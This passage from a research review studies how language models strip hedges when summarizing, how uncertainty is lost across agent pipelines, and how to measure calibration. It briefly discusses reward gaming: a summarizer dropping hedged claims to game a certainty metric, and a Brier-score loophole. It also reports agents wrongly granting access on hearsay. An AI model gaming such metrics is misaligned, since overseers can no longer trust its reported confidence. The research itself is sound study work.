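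| Wording of the note | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Probably", "may", "might" | 0% | 0% | 13% | 13% | 9% |
| "Unverified", "not confirmed", "never checked" | 0% | 1% | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| "Rumor has it", "someone said", "reportedly" | 37% | 27% | 54% | 40% | 36% |
| "Reportedly" alone | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 68% |

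Most hedges greatly reduced the number of wrong decisions, but "reportedly" had no effect on four of the five models. It also accounts for much of the average rate of wrong decisions with hearsay phrases. Judging from the figures, the other two hearsay phrases averaged between 0% and about 40%, depending on the model. Attributing the flat claim to a user made little difference, except with Claude Haiku 4.5, where the rate fell to 47%.

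The models' explanations suggest different reasons for the result with "reportedly". In the 19 decisions where GPT-4o mini and Llama each granted access, their explanations never cited the word as a reason for doubt. Claude Sonnet 4.6's explanations noted the lack of verification in 18 of 19 decisions, but the model still granted access. These counts come from a keyword search, and a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached the decision. Still, a summary that keeps "reportedly" may not preserve the word's effect on later decisions.

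Newer models may handle hearsay better. In a follow-up test, GPT-5.4 wrongly granted only 5% of requests when the note used hearsay wording. But the results depend on the task. When Kwon had agents approve expenses from an overstated budget, GPT-4o mini approved just as many when the figure came with "probably" or "rumor has it" as when it had no hedge. It became more careful only when it read in the note that nobody had reconciled the figure.

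Because the claim about Alice was always false, every hedge in the main test was helpful. Kwon therefore also tested correct notes labeled "unverified". An unwarranted hedge can make an accurate memory much less useful, since agents needlessly referred between 0% (Qwen) and 74% (Claude Haiku 4.5) of these decisions to someone else.

### Choices that hide the alternatives

Each step of an agent's work often passes the next something more compact than a note, such as a search query, a call to another program or the contents of a table cell. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that these formats record what a model chose but omit how close the alternatives were. They use "confidence laundering" for cases where an uncertain choice then looks reliable because it arrives in a tidy, usable form.

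Suppose a model is choosing between three search queries. Here are the probabilities it might give them in two different situations:

π₁ = (0.95, 0.03, 0.02)

π₂ = (0.36, 0.34, 0.30)

If the software sends the most probable query, it sends the first one in both cases, although the first choice is nearly certain and the second is almost a three-way tie. Entropy measures the difference:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

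This gives 0.33 bits for π₁ and 1.58 bits for π₂, which is almost the maximum for three options. The query itself carries none of this information. If Φ is the step that turns the probabilities into a single query, and g is any method of estimating confidence from the query alone, then

Φ(π₁) = Φ(π₂), so g(Φ(π₁)) = g(Φ(π₂))

However good its method is, a receiver that has only the query must give the near-certain choice and the near-tie the same confidence. The proof doesn't cover a receiver that also has the user's question. That receiver could ask the first model the same question several more times and see how much the queries vary, though this takes more computation and requires access to the model.

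In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks where the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born. The search results name two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard, but the model chooses Zimmer and passes on only that he wrote the soundtrack and was born in Germany. The next step receives no sign that the user could have meant either composer. As with a length limit, the doubt is left out of the first text, so comparing that text with a later one would not reveal the loss.

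### Adding a signal of doubt

In one experiment, Shi and colleagues found that every receiving model they tested was less overconfident when it got a signal about the first model's uncertainty. They don't explain how they measured overconfidence or report whether the models became too cautious, so the result indicates that the signal reduces overconfidence but isn't a reliable measure of how much.

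A second experiment tested which kind of signal best reveals uncertainty. A small model, Qwen-1.5B, answered questions from HotpotQA using web search. Shi and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and labelled the question uncertain if the answers varied widely in meaning. This measure is close to the one used for internal confidence in earlier sections. They then tested how well a second program could identify the uncertain questions from what the first model passed on.

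| Information passed on | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and a score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a description of the doubt in words | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and hidden states | 0.874 | 89.3% |

Hidden states, the numbers inside a model as it processes text, gave the best results. Written descriptions achieved about 65% of the hidden states' improvement in AUROC over the bare answer, compared with 19% for the score. The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. In the paper's breakdown by difficulty, about 79% of the questions count as highly uncertain. If the same cut-off applied here, a program that always answered "uncertain" would have been as accurate as the written descriptions.

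Shi and colleagues argue that a single confidence score isn't enough because it doesn't show what is doubtful or what to do about it. A score of 0.6 could mean that the question was ambiguous, that the search results were thin or that two sources disagreed. The best response might be to ask the user, search again or compare the sources, respectively. A short description can distinguish between these situations, and Shi and colleagues suggest that hidden states preserve more detail.

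Their experiment doesn't test that argument directly, because the second program only had to decide whether an answer was uncertain, not why. A good enough score would have sufficed. For example, the spread of the 20 sampled answers would have identified the uncertain cases almost perfectly, since it also determined the labels. The low result for scores therefore reflects the particular score they used.

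### A number attached to the wrong claim

A confidence value can also survive but lose its connection to the claim it described. The survey *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls one form of this "structural flattening". It can happen when a system converts a network of linked claims, each with its own uncertainty, into a simpler format.

Suppose a travel assistant is certain that the ferry is not running today and 60% confident that it will be back on Monday, but the database has room for only one confidence value per ferry. If the software stores the average, 0.8, it understates confidence in the first claim and overstates it in the second. If it stores 0.6, a later program might treat today's cancellation as doubtful. A check for missing values would pass either record, since the confidence field is filled in.

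The survey describes related errors that don't depend on layout. A score for the quality of one retrieved document can end up being used as a score for the whole answer, and a score meant to help people decide what to review can end up automatically controlling whether the system acts. Xia and colleagues also note that a single score is easy to pass between programs but carries little information, while a richer description needs a format the receiving program can use. They identify these problems from the literature and don't measure how often they occur.

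Kwon's earlier test compared labelled fields with bracketed asides as ways of marking doubt in compressed notes. The experiment with Qwen-1.5B varied the information passed on, but not its layout. Neither shows whether a table, a bulleted list or JSON loses more hedges than a paragraph with the same content.

### What it costs to pass on more detail

Written explanations take up space, and each later step has to process them again. *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group as *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, passes on hidden states to try to avoid this. The first step sends a list of possible answers, a probability for each and a compressed set of hidden states. A small trained network then updates the probabilities as new evidence arrives.

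One example shows why the doubt needs updating as well as preserving. On a statistics question, the first step gave answer D a probability of 92% and answer B only 5%. A worked solution then raised B to 77%, and a check of that solution raised it to 87%. The system's uncertainty about its preferred answer went from 8% to 23% and back to 13%. A hedge copied unchanged from the first step would have described doubt about an answer the system no longer gave. (Shi and colleagues picked this example after seeing the results.)

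In tests with two small models on four sets of questions, LProp used on average 61% fewer tokens than AUQ, a method in which the agent writes down its confidence and the reasons for it, keeps both in memory and reconsiders doubtful decisions. On BoolQ with Qwen3-8B, LProp used 578 tokens per question and AUQ used 4,733. These totals include the tokens used for reconsidering, so they overstate how many the written explanation alone requires.

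A separate comparison replaced the hidden states with a text summary of at most 128 tokens covering the first step's evidence. The table shows the share of correct final answers with Qwen3-8B.

| Information passed on | BoolQ | StrategyQA | MMLU mathematics | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities only | 78.1% | 66.7% | 89.8% | 47.3% |
| Text summary | 82.5% | 73.3% | 90.8% | 49.6% |
| Probabilities and hidden states | 84.0% | 75.2% | 91.4% | 51.4% |

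The text summary came within two percentage points of the hidden states on every dataset and beat the probabilities alone. This supports the view that numbers by themselves leave out useful information, although the summary described evidence as well as doubt. Writing a 128-token summary and reading it once would add about 256 tokens to each question. That is about 44% of the 578 tokens LProp used on BoolQ, but only about 3% of the 8,260 it used on HotpotQA.

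People can also inspect text, a practical advantage that these scores don't measure. Someone who reads "the search results name two composers" can check the results and decide whether the doubt is justified. A confidence score is less informative, but a person can still compare it with how often the answers are right. Nobody can read a list of hidden-state values this way. In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi and colleagues accept this point and recommend adding a readable summary wherever people need to review the system's work.

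Hidden states are also harder to use than written hedges. Shi and colleagues note that LProp can't work with a model that provides only text or word probabilities. Its trained parts fit one model's internal representation, so they may need retraining if the model changes. A written hedge works with any model that can read it and takes it into account.

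## Why do models drop hedges, and what helps to keep them?

No single cause explains why models drop hedges. Shortening a text contributes, but hedges also disappear from rewrites as long as the original, and models can usually recognize a hedge when asked about it. Training on human preferences and habits learned from particular kinds of writing are plausible causes, but the evidence for them is indirect. Explicit instructions and clearer ways of recording doubt help to keep hedges, though neither is reliable. Most of this evidence concerns doubt in a source text, while the work on preference training concerns how models express doubt in their own answers.

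### Shortening

Hedges take up words, so a model that has to shorten a text may cut them first. Belem and colleagues tested this explanation on their rewritten scientific findings, using a regression that controlled for changes in length, similarity of meaning and the rewriting model. Shorter outputs were more likely to sound more certain than the source. But asking for a newspaper version increased certainty even after these adjustments. The link with length may also be partly circular, since changing "may cause" to "causes" shortens a sentence.

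They then looked only at rewrites within one word of the source's length. For several models, about 45% to 55% of the newspaper versions in this group sounded more certain. A one-word margin leaves room to delete a "may", but these models were clearly not condensing the sentence as a whole. Ansari's radiology reports fit this result, since they lost hedges while growing to about four times their original length.

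Length limits do matter when they are very tight. In Kwon's first test of compressed notes, the strongest model kept the uncertainty every time at four fairly loose limits, including one of eight words per note. Kwon had to add much tighter limits to study how hedges get lost.

### Randomness and prior belief

When Belem and colleagues had models always choose the most probable word, instead of choosing partly at random as they usually do, certainty distortion on the scientific findings rose by 9% to 20%, depending on the model. This suggests that chance is not the main reason models drop hedges.

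Peters and Chin-Yee found the opposite for overgeneralization. The odds that a summary contained a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0, the least random setting, than at 0.7. Both results could be true, because their study mostly measured tense and scope. The prompt for paraphrasing findings also discouraged copying phrases, which may have made a firm synonym the most probable choice. With an ordinary request for a summary, the most probable wording may be closer to the source. Neither study tested this explanation.

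Belem and colleagues found little sign that models strengthen claims they agree with and weaken those they disagree with. They elicited each model's stance and certainty about each scientific claim, combined the two into one score, and compared that score with how much the claim's certainty changed when the model rewrote it. The rank correlation was about −0.1.

Deleting the hedge in the ferry example brought the text closer to the model's internal confidence, but the result above gives no sign that models mainly delete hedges from claims they have good reason to believe. If they did, a firmer summary would tell the reader something useful. However, the test used elicited beliefs, which can differ from internal confidence as measured by repeated sampling.

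### Recognizing a hedge and keeping it

Models seem to drop hedges even when they can interpret them. Du and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 500 short clinical snippets, 100 for each of their five levels of doubt. The model had to quote the words that showed how certain a diagnosis was and then choose the level. It chose correctly 78.4% of the time. But when it wrote summaries and patient versions under the plain prompts, fewer than half of the diagnoses that survived kept their level.

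The model mostly had trouble telling neighbouring levels of certainty apart. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 95 out of 100 for firm denials but only 72 for "probable" and 67 for "possible". The last two scores rose to 83 and 76 when the model saw several snippets together, presumably because it could compare them. Confusing "probable" with "possible" can't explain why the rewrites often dropped the cue altogether, which was their main problem.

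The two tasks aren't perfectly comparable because the classification prompt defined the levels, each snippet was much shorter than a full document, and the mix of levels differed. Still, GPT-5.4 mini shows the same gap in the experiments by Belem and colleagues. As a judge, it detected nearly all deliberate decreases in certainty, but it changed the certainty of about two in five findings when it rewrote them as news. Models seem able to detect hedges when asked to, but an ordinary rewrite request doesn't make them prioritize keeping those hedges.

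### Habits of genre

Models may also imitate the kind of writing they are asked for. When Belem and colleagues asked for newspaper sentences, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often opened with phrases like "Scientists have" and used firm verbs such as "discovered". Their distortion rates were 26.7 and 15.1 percentage points higher than for plain paraphrases. GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the researchers' voice, as in "We find", and its rate rose by only 6.8 points.

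Genre can account for part of the difference between tasks, but models also changed the certainty of many plain paraphrases, which have no obvious genre to imitate. Radiology reports are also hard to explain this way, because they have their own conventions for expressing degrees of doubt, and a model that had learned them should tend to keep the hedges. Du and colleagues suggest that the training data contain many simplified texts from which writers have removed hedges. Testing this would require training models on different data and comparing their rewrites.

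### Preference training

After learning to predict text, most chatbots go through further training on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. The chatbot then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer answers without hedges, or the reward model scores those answers higher, this training will discourage hedging.

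Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for such a bias at three points. They first compared versions of early GPT and Llama models from before and after preference training, mostly with prompts that asked the models to express their certainty. The earlier versions used more hedges than boosters, and the reverse was true of the later ones.

Next they tested an open reward model on questions about capital cities, each paired with the opening of an answer, such as "I think it's". Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, boosters 0.82 and hedges −1.86.

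In the preference data behind that reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones. Boosters were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. People therefore did not prefer boosters as such, and their bias against hedges was small compared with the reward model's.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. The prompts pushed the chatbots to include some marker of certainty, and the reward model scored boosters above hedges. Rewriting usually involves a choice between a hedge and a plain statement, and plain statements outscored hedges by even more. But the reward model scored only the openings of answers, without the answers themselves, so its scores may not carry over to full texts. One of the datasets contained ratings of summaries, which would be more relevant, but Zhou and colleagues report only combined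 figures.

Newer reward models have a similar bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the reward model from the earlier study and four that rank near the top of a standard benchmark. They compared direct answers with the same answers prefaced with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A good reward model should score a correct answer above a wrong one even when the correct answer is hedged, and should score a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one. All five scored the confident wrong answer higher. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%.

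The bias can be reduced without retraining. Inside a reward model, each answer is represented by a list of numbers, h. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists over hedged answers and over direct ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction, p, scaled to length 1. They then removed the part of each new answer's representation that lay along this direction:

h′ = h − α(p · h)p

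With α = 1, the correction removes that part completely. It reduced the bias in all five models, and average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%. The corrected models still preferred direct answers when they could identify the right answer and hedged answers when they could not.

A related correction for answers labelled with low, medium or high confidence had less consistent results. At full strength, it raised the correlation between the preferred label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one reward model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, a loss that half strength avoided.

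This evidence doesn't show that preference training causes models to drop hedges from other people's texts. Fein and colleagues didn't examine how chatbots acquire the bias during training, and both studies tested question answering rather than rewriting. The rewriting results are also too mixed for a simple explanation. GPT-5.4 lowered the certainty of news sentences more often than it raised it, although it has presumably had preference training too. A direct test would have the same model rewrite the same sentences before and after preference training.

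### Asking the model to preserve certainty

The simplest remedy is to ask the model to keep the hedges. Belem and colleagues added three short instructions to their prompts, one after another: to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, the average share of altered findings fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for newspaper versions.

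Most of this improvement came from the general instructions, which reduced the rates to about 43% and 47% before the models were told anything about certainty. The instruction about certainty mainly changed the direction of the errors. With it, 19.4% of paraphrases sounded more certain than the source and 20.7% less certain, compared with 26.7% and 23.9% under the original prompt.

The errors therefore averaged out, but two in five findings still changed. An opposite error in another summary doesn't help someone who relies on only one.

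Du and colleagues tested a more detailed prompt for clinical notes, with instructions to use only information from the source, add no diagnoses or interpretations, and keep uncertain statements uncertain. The table shows the results for diagnoses that remained in the new text, with the change from the plain prompt in percentage points.

| Model and task | Kept original level of doubt | Change | Became definite | Change |
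|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, summary | 62.5% | +19.2 | 24.6% | −17.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, patient version | 43.4% | +9.7 | 40.1% | −4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, summary | 62.5% | +17.0 | 23.6% | −14.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, patient version | 46.1% | +7.1 | 37.0% | −5.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b, summary | 56.2% | +11.8 | 29.3% | −8.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b, patient version | 47.7% | +10.0 | 34.4% | −8.4 |

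The prompt also led models to keep more diagnoses. In Claude's summaries, the share of all original diagnoses kept with the right level of doubt rose from 24% to 42%. Some of this gain may come from longer summaries, so a fair test of the prompt would hold length constant.

The benefit is less clear for Claude's patient versions. A smaller share of the retained diagnoses became definite, but Claude also retained more diagnoses, so about 15 of every 100 in the source became definite statements under either prompt. Patients would have seen more correctly hedged diagnoses and about the same number of overconfident ones.

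A general instruction to be accurate can make models overgeneralize more. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 1.9 times as high as with a simple request for a summary. DeepSeek's rate of generalized conclusions on medical abstracts rose from 46% to 87%, and ChatGPT-4o's from 65% to 80%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, with its rate falling from 31% to 24%. Telling models to take a deep breath and work step by step made no significant difference overall.

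Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy might make it more likely, much as telling people not to think of an elephant makes them think of one, but they didn't test this. Their measure also depends on tense, which makes the result hard to compare with the others. They propose that developers add a hidden instruction to use the past tense. This would improve the score almost by definition, but it wouldn't restore a missing "may".

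Together, the three studies suggest that telling a model which property to preserve works better than asking it to be accurate. Kaliutau's checklist had a similar effect on models checking rewrites.

### Labelled fields and bracketed asides

Another approach is to change how the source expresses doubt before a model compresses it. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon compared two ways of writing the same note. For the ferry, they would look like this:

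- **Bracketed aside:** The ferry will be back on Monday (per the harbour office; unconfirmed)
- **Labelled fields:** The ferry will be back on Monday / SOURCE: the harbour office / CERTAINTY: unconfirmed

The idea came from a small pilot in which a model repaired notes that had lost their hedges. The model usually restored the doubt in brackets, and the next compression removed it again. The repair changed eight of ten notes but none of the final results. In four notes the model happened to restore the doubt on a labelled line, and the doubt survived in three of them, compared with none of the four notes with brackets.

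The main experiment tested this difference more carefully.

1. Kwon wrote 60 claims in seven categories, including medicine, news and scheduling, and put each into both formats.
2. A model received one of these notes among unrelated ones, eight notes in all, and had to compress them to 25 words or, in a harder condition, 12.
3. Both formats appeared with the same unrelated notes in the same positions.
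4. The blind reader described earlier judged whether the doubt had survived.
5. Kwon ran each combination three times, for 360 trials per format on each model.

| Result | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt kept, labelled fields | 30.3% | 56.1% |
| Doubt kept, bracketed aside | 14.4% | 40.8% |
| Claims that did better with fields | 37 | 30 |
| Claims that did better with brackets | 2 | 8 |
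| Ties | 21 | 22 |

These percentages count a dropped claim as a failure. Haiku kept 161 claims from the labelled notes and preserved the hedge in 68% of them, compared with 39% of the 132 claims it kept from the bracketed notes. Labelling therefore helped Haiku keep both claims and hedges. Sonnet dropped about as many claims in one format as in the other, so nearly all the benefit of labelling came from keeping hedges.

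An earlier version of the experiment used only ten claims, all about office work. At the same two limits on word count, the advantage of labelled fields was 3.7 points on each model, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Tests of the ten claims at more limits also seemed to show that the format mattered for some Claude models and not for others. With 60 claims, the advantage was about 15 points on both Haiku and Sonnet, and the apparent difference between the two models disappeared.

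Kwon wrote most of the 60 claims after seeing the disappointing first result, so the claims might have favoured the labels by accident. To check for this, Kwon wrote another 60 and published a prediction and a rule for judging it before running the test on Haiku. Labelled fields kept the doubt in 28.6% of trials and brackets in 13.1%, almost the same difference as before.

### Which part of the format helps?

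Labelled notes differ from bracketed ones in several ways, so Kwon tested more formats that changed one or two features at a time. One added an irrelevant sentence, "Filed with the rest", to the bracketed version, making it the longest format. Another stated the source and the certainty in full sentences. The table shows how much each change affected the share of trials that kept the doubt.

| Change | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
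|---|---|---|
| Adding labels to separate lines | +9.7 | +12.8 |
| Moving the bracketed text to separate lines | +6.1 | +2.5 |
| Removing the brackets only | +6.7 | +12.8 |
| Then using full sentences | +12.5 | +0.6 |
| Adding an irrelevant sentence | +0.8 | −10.3 |

The first two rows add up to the whole advantage of labelled fields over brackets. Labels helped on both models, but extra length didn't help on either. Length appeared to hurt on Sonnet, but this is doubtful because a word-based checker found a difference in the opposite direction. That checker also found almost no benefit from labels, but it can't recognize a label such as "CERTAINTY: rumor" as a sign of doubt, so the evidence for labels in particular comes from the blind reader.

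Full sentences did about as well as labelled fields on both models. A system that stores ordinary prose could write "This came from the harbour office. It is unconfirmed" and get much of the same benefit. Labels have the added advantage that a simple program can check them. For example, the program can reject a record whose certainty field reads "asserted" when the source hedges the claim, though it will miss the false entry if it fails to detect the hedge.

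The conditions were artificial. Kwon wrote all the claims, both models came from one company, and the 25-word limit left about three words for each of the eight notes. The advantage of labels was small at looser limits. Even with labels, Haiku dropped the uncertainty or the whole claim in about 70% of trials.

### Checking a note before storing it

The checking program from Kwon's *FACTWASH* can also check each new note before a system saves it. It matches each sentence in the note with the source sentence that shares the most content words, then checks whether anything is missing, such as a hedge or a date. Depending on what it finds, it accepts the note, sends it back for a rewrite or rejects it. If no source sentence matches, it marks the note as uncheckable.

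This word-based check flagged 19 of the 20 misleading notes among the 44 from hearsay conversations, and about one in four of its flags was a false alarm. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 caught only 6 and 10 of the misleading notes, respectively, when they judged the same notes directly. Haiku did better than the check on 46 notes with deliberately unusual wording, catching 92% of the misleading ones compared with the check's 58%.

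Combining the two methods didn't solve the problem. When Kwon let a model add flags to notes that the program had passed, the share of misleading notes caught rose to 93% on the unusually worded notes. On the realistic notes, it caught nothing new, and all three flags it added were wrong. By default, the model can only cancel a flag, so it can reduce false alarms but can't find missed hedges. This costs about one cent per hundred notes.

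The failed repairs in the pilot suggest that such a check should run after the last compression, because a check on the first version can't protect a note that another model will compress later. The program has to compare the last stored version with the original source, so the system must keep that source.

Storing every message word for word, as in the control condition of *Manufactured Confidence*, keeps hedges from being lost at that step. But the full text takes more space, and a later model can still drop the hedge when it summarizes the retrieved text. Checking a second source tests the claim itself instead of preserving the doubt, though two notes based on the same rumour wouldn't count as two sources. For example, an agent could look Alice up in the company's permission records before granting her access.

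### Training on faithful rewrites

Belem and colleagues propose training models on rewrites that preserve certainty, or rewarding such rewrites in reinforcement learning. Du and colleagues suggest training on their clinical benchmark. Neither study tested its proposal, but related work on models' own uncertainty shows some of the difficulties.

A model can learn to hedge too much if hedging protects it from criticism. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, guards against this by reducing the reward R when a caption contains too many hedges:

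R_new = R × exp(−0.1 × max(0, n − n_free))

Here n is the number of hedges and n_free is the number allowed without penalty. One hedge over the allowance cuts the reward by about 10%, and five cut it by 39%. Longer captions have a larger allowance, so the penalty is strictest for short ones. The penalty depends only on the number of hedges, not on whether they are justified. A similar rule for summaries could discourage a model from keeping hedges when the source has many.

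Rewards for calibration can have loopholes too. A model rewarded only for its Brier score could get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues avoid this by also rewarding correct answers. A summarizer rewarded only for preserving levels of certainty could similarly drop every hedged claim, since a missing claim can't have the wrong level of certainty. The reward would also need to penalize dropped claims.

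It would also need to score each claim separately. Suppose a model makes one claim sound 0.2 more certain and another 0.2 less certain. The average δ is zero, although both claims have changed. The average size of the changes, |δ|, is 0.2, so using it would penalize the balanced errors that remained when Belem and colleagues asked models to preserve certainty.

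## How should calibration be measured when caveats may be stripped?

Researchers should measure calibration on the text that reaches the reader and compare that text, claim by claim, with the model's first answer. The first answer alone can score perfectly even if a summarizer then removes half the hedges. Nearly all the evidence here concerns a model's doubt about its own answers, though the methods for splitting text into claims also apply to source documents.

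### Two errors that can cancel

For a single claim, let i be the model's internal confidence, c₁ the expressed certainty of the first text and c₂ that of the final text. Then

c₂ − i = (c₁ − i) + (c₂ − c₁)

The total error is the sum of an expression error (c₁ − i), which the model makes when it first words the claim, and a transformation error (c₂ − c₁), which is the δ that Belem and colleagues define. In the ferry example, where i, c₁ and c₂ were 0.95, 0.6 and 1.0, this gives

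0.05 = −0.35 + 0.40

Adding average errors from separate studies can overstate the total error, because the error in the first answer and the shift from summarizing can cancel. Suppose one study finds that the certainty expressed in first answers differs from the model's internal confidence by 0.3 on average, and another finds that summarizing shifts certainty by 0.2 on average, with both ignoring direction. The average error in the final summaries would be 0.5 if the summarizer always pushed claims further in the direction they were already wrong, but could be as low as 0.1 if it always pushed them back.

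The equation also requires a single scale. The two c₁ terms cancel only if they have the same value, so the same scorer has to rate the first text in both comparisons. Most existing measures don't allow this. Neither a pairwise judge's verdict of "slightly more certain" nor a certainty distortion rate can be added to a gap of 0.35.

The measure of internal confidence has to stay the same too. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared the confidence four models reported with the confidence implied by their word probabilities. Reported confidence was much better at predicting whether a model would later commit to its answer or abstain than whether the answer was correct. Calibrated word probabilities were more closely tied to correctness. Kumaran concludes that the two measures are not interchangeable, so researchers who switched between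 them would mistake the difference for an error in wording.

Neither error involves the truth. To bring it in, let a be the share of claims of this kind that are correct:

c₂ − a = (i − a) + (c₁ − i) + (c₂ − c₁)

The extra term, i − a, is the model's own miscalibration. A summary can mislead a reader because the model was overconfident, because the model didn't express its uncertainty, or because the summarizer removed the caveat, and each problem needs a different fix.

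### Has anyone measured both errors on the same outputs?

No published study appears to have measured both errors on the same outputs with an ordinary summarizer. The closest is probably Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, whose experiment yields all three numbers:

1. A model answers a question 20 times. A program groups the answers by meaning and uses the share in the largest group as one measure of internal confidence.
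2. Three small language models score how certain one answer from that group sounds.
3. A formula fitted to earlier right and wrong answers corrects the confidence value, and the program looks up hedges that match the corrected value.
4. Another model rewrites the answer with those hedges, and the three models score it again.

With this measure of confidence, the rewriting reduced calibration error in the wording by 45% to 59% when the formula was fitted and tested on the same dataset. But Yeh and colleagues compare the wording with correctness without separating the two errors. Their rewriting step is also designed to add hedges, so it doesn't show what happens when a summarizer removes them. The improvement may be somewhat overstated, because the three models that scored the rewritten answers had also scored the hedges in the lookup list.

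The metacognitive feedback experiments by Liu and colleagues have the same limitation. Experimenters could answer the question with either set-up by replacing the last step with a plain request to summarize the answer in one sentence.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured a model's internal confidence and how people interpreted its explanations on the same questions, varying both the hedging and the length. However, they told the model how sure to sound in each explanation, and it wrote the short explanations from scratch instead of shortening the long ones.

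### A worked example with 100 claims

Suppose a model makes 100 claims. It states 60 without hedging, and readers take each of these to be 95% likely. It hedges the other 40, and readers take each of these to be 70% likely. If 57 of the unhedged claims and 28 of the hedged ones are true, the calibration error is zero.

A summarizer then strips the hedges from 20 claims at random, 14 of which are true. Readers now see 80 flat claims and still take each to be 95% likely, but only 71 of them, or 88.75%, are true. The 20 claims that kept their hedges are still well calibrated. The overall error is

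0.8 × (95 − 88.75) + 0.2 × 0 = 5 points

For the 20 stripped claims alone, the error is 95 − 70 = 25 points. The overall figure is much smaller because it also averages in the 80 claims whose wording didn't change. Scoring only the first answer would give an error of zero.

If the summarizer deletes those 20 claims instead, the calibration error stays at zero but coverage falls to 80%. The table also includes a case where the summarizer strips the hedges from 20 well-chosen claims, 19 of which are true.

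| Version | Claims shown | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 0 | 0.113 |
| 20 hedges stripped at random | 100 | 5 points | 0.125 |
| 20 hedges stripped, 19 from true claims | 100 | 5 points | 0.100 |
| 20 hedged claims deleted at random | 80 | 0 | 0.088 |

Removing hedges mostly from true claims produces the same calibration error as removing them at random, but for a different reason. The share of flat claims that are true stays at 95%, while only 9 of the 20 remaining hedged claims are true and readers still take those to be 70% likely. The Brier score improves because the wording now separates true claims from false ones better than it did before. Calibration error alone would not distinguish a summarizer that removes hedges with good judgement from one that removes them at random.

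Deletion has the best Brier score in the table only because the deleted claims were harder to predict than average. The 80 surviving claims scored 0.088 both in the original text and after deletion. A fair comparison therefore scores the surviving claims in both versions and separately reports how many were deleted.

Errors can also cancel across claims. If readers had read the flat claims as only 88.75% likely, the calibration error would have started at 3.75 points, and stripping 20 hedges at random would have reduced it to zero. The summary would have looked better calibrated than the original, even though 20 doubtful claims had lost their hedges.

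### How evaluations lose caveats themselves

An evaluation can strip caveats before scoring a reply. Many question-answering tests reduce the reply to a short answer and compare that with a reference answer. If a program extracts "Monday" from "probably Monday, but this is unconfirmed", the hedged reply gets the same score as an unhedged "Monday".

Band and colleagues avoid this by using two models. One reads the whole paragraph and lists every answer the paragraph gives to a question. The other rereads the paragraph and assigns each answer a probability, so the hedge can affect the probability even though it isn't part of the answer.

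Refusals cause a related problem. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) excludes replies such as "I don't know the answer" when computing calibration error, but counts them as zero confidence when computing AUROC. Each choice is reasonable, but if a model refuses 40 questions out of 100, its calibration error covers only the other 60, while its AUROC covers all 100.

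A model usually splits longer texts into atomic claims that a checker can test one at a time. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) defines an atomic claim as a minimal fact and requires it to be indivisible, semantically intact, verifiable and independent of context. These requirements don't mention certainty, so a model following them has no explicit reason to keep a word like "may". A strict reader could argue that dropping the word breaks semantic integrity, since the new claim would be inconsistent with the original.

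Newer prompts for splitting text into claims do more to preserve caveats. The one in *CREDENCE* (2026) includes an instruction to keep each claim's modality or reporting verb and never to turn a reported intention into an event. The automatic check on that rule covers only 27 reporting verbs, such as "claimed", "alleged" and "suggested", in a limited range of forms, so it would miss the loss of "probably".

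*TriQua* (2026) represents a simple fact as two things and a relation between them, with optional qualifiers. Its prompt requires "not" to go in the relation, never in a qualifier. Otherwise, "the ferry is not running today" could become "the ferry is running today" with the qualifier "not", and a checker that ignored qualifiers would test the opposite claim. A hedge stored as a qualifier could be lost in the same way, and the loss would be harder to notice.

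Band and colleagues scored biographies claim by claim, giving each claim a confidence value. For verbal hedges, they gave the scoring model a short list of phrases with probabilities from a study of human readers. They noticed that their hedging models gained accuracy partly by making vaguer claims that were still correct. A claim-level score can therefore improve because a text became less specific, so an evaluation should check for lost detail as well as lost hedges.

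### Graders that penalize extra words

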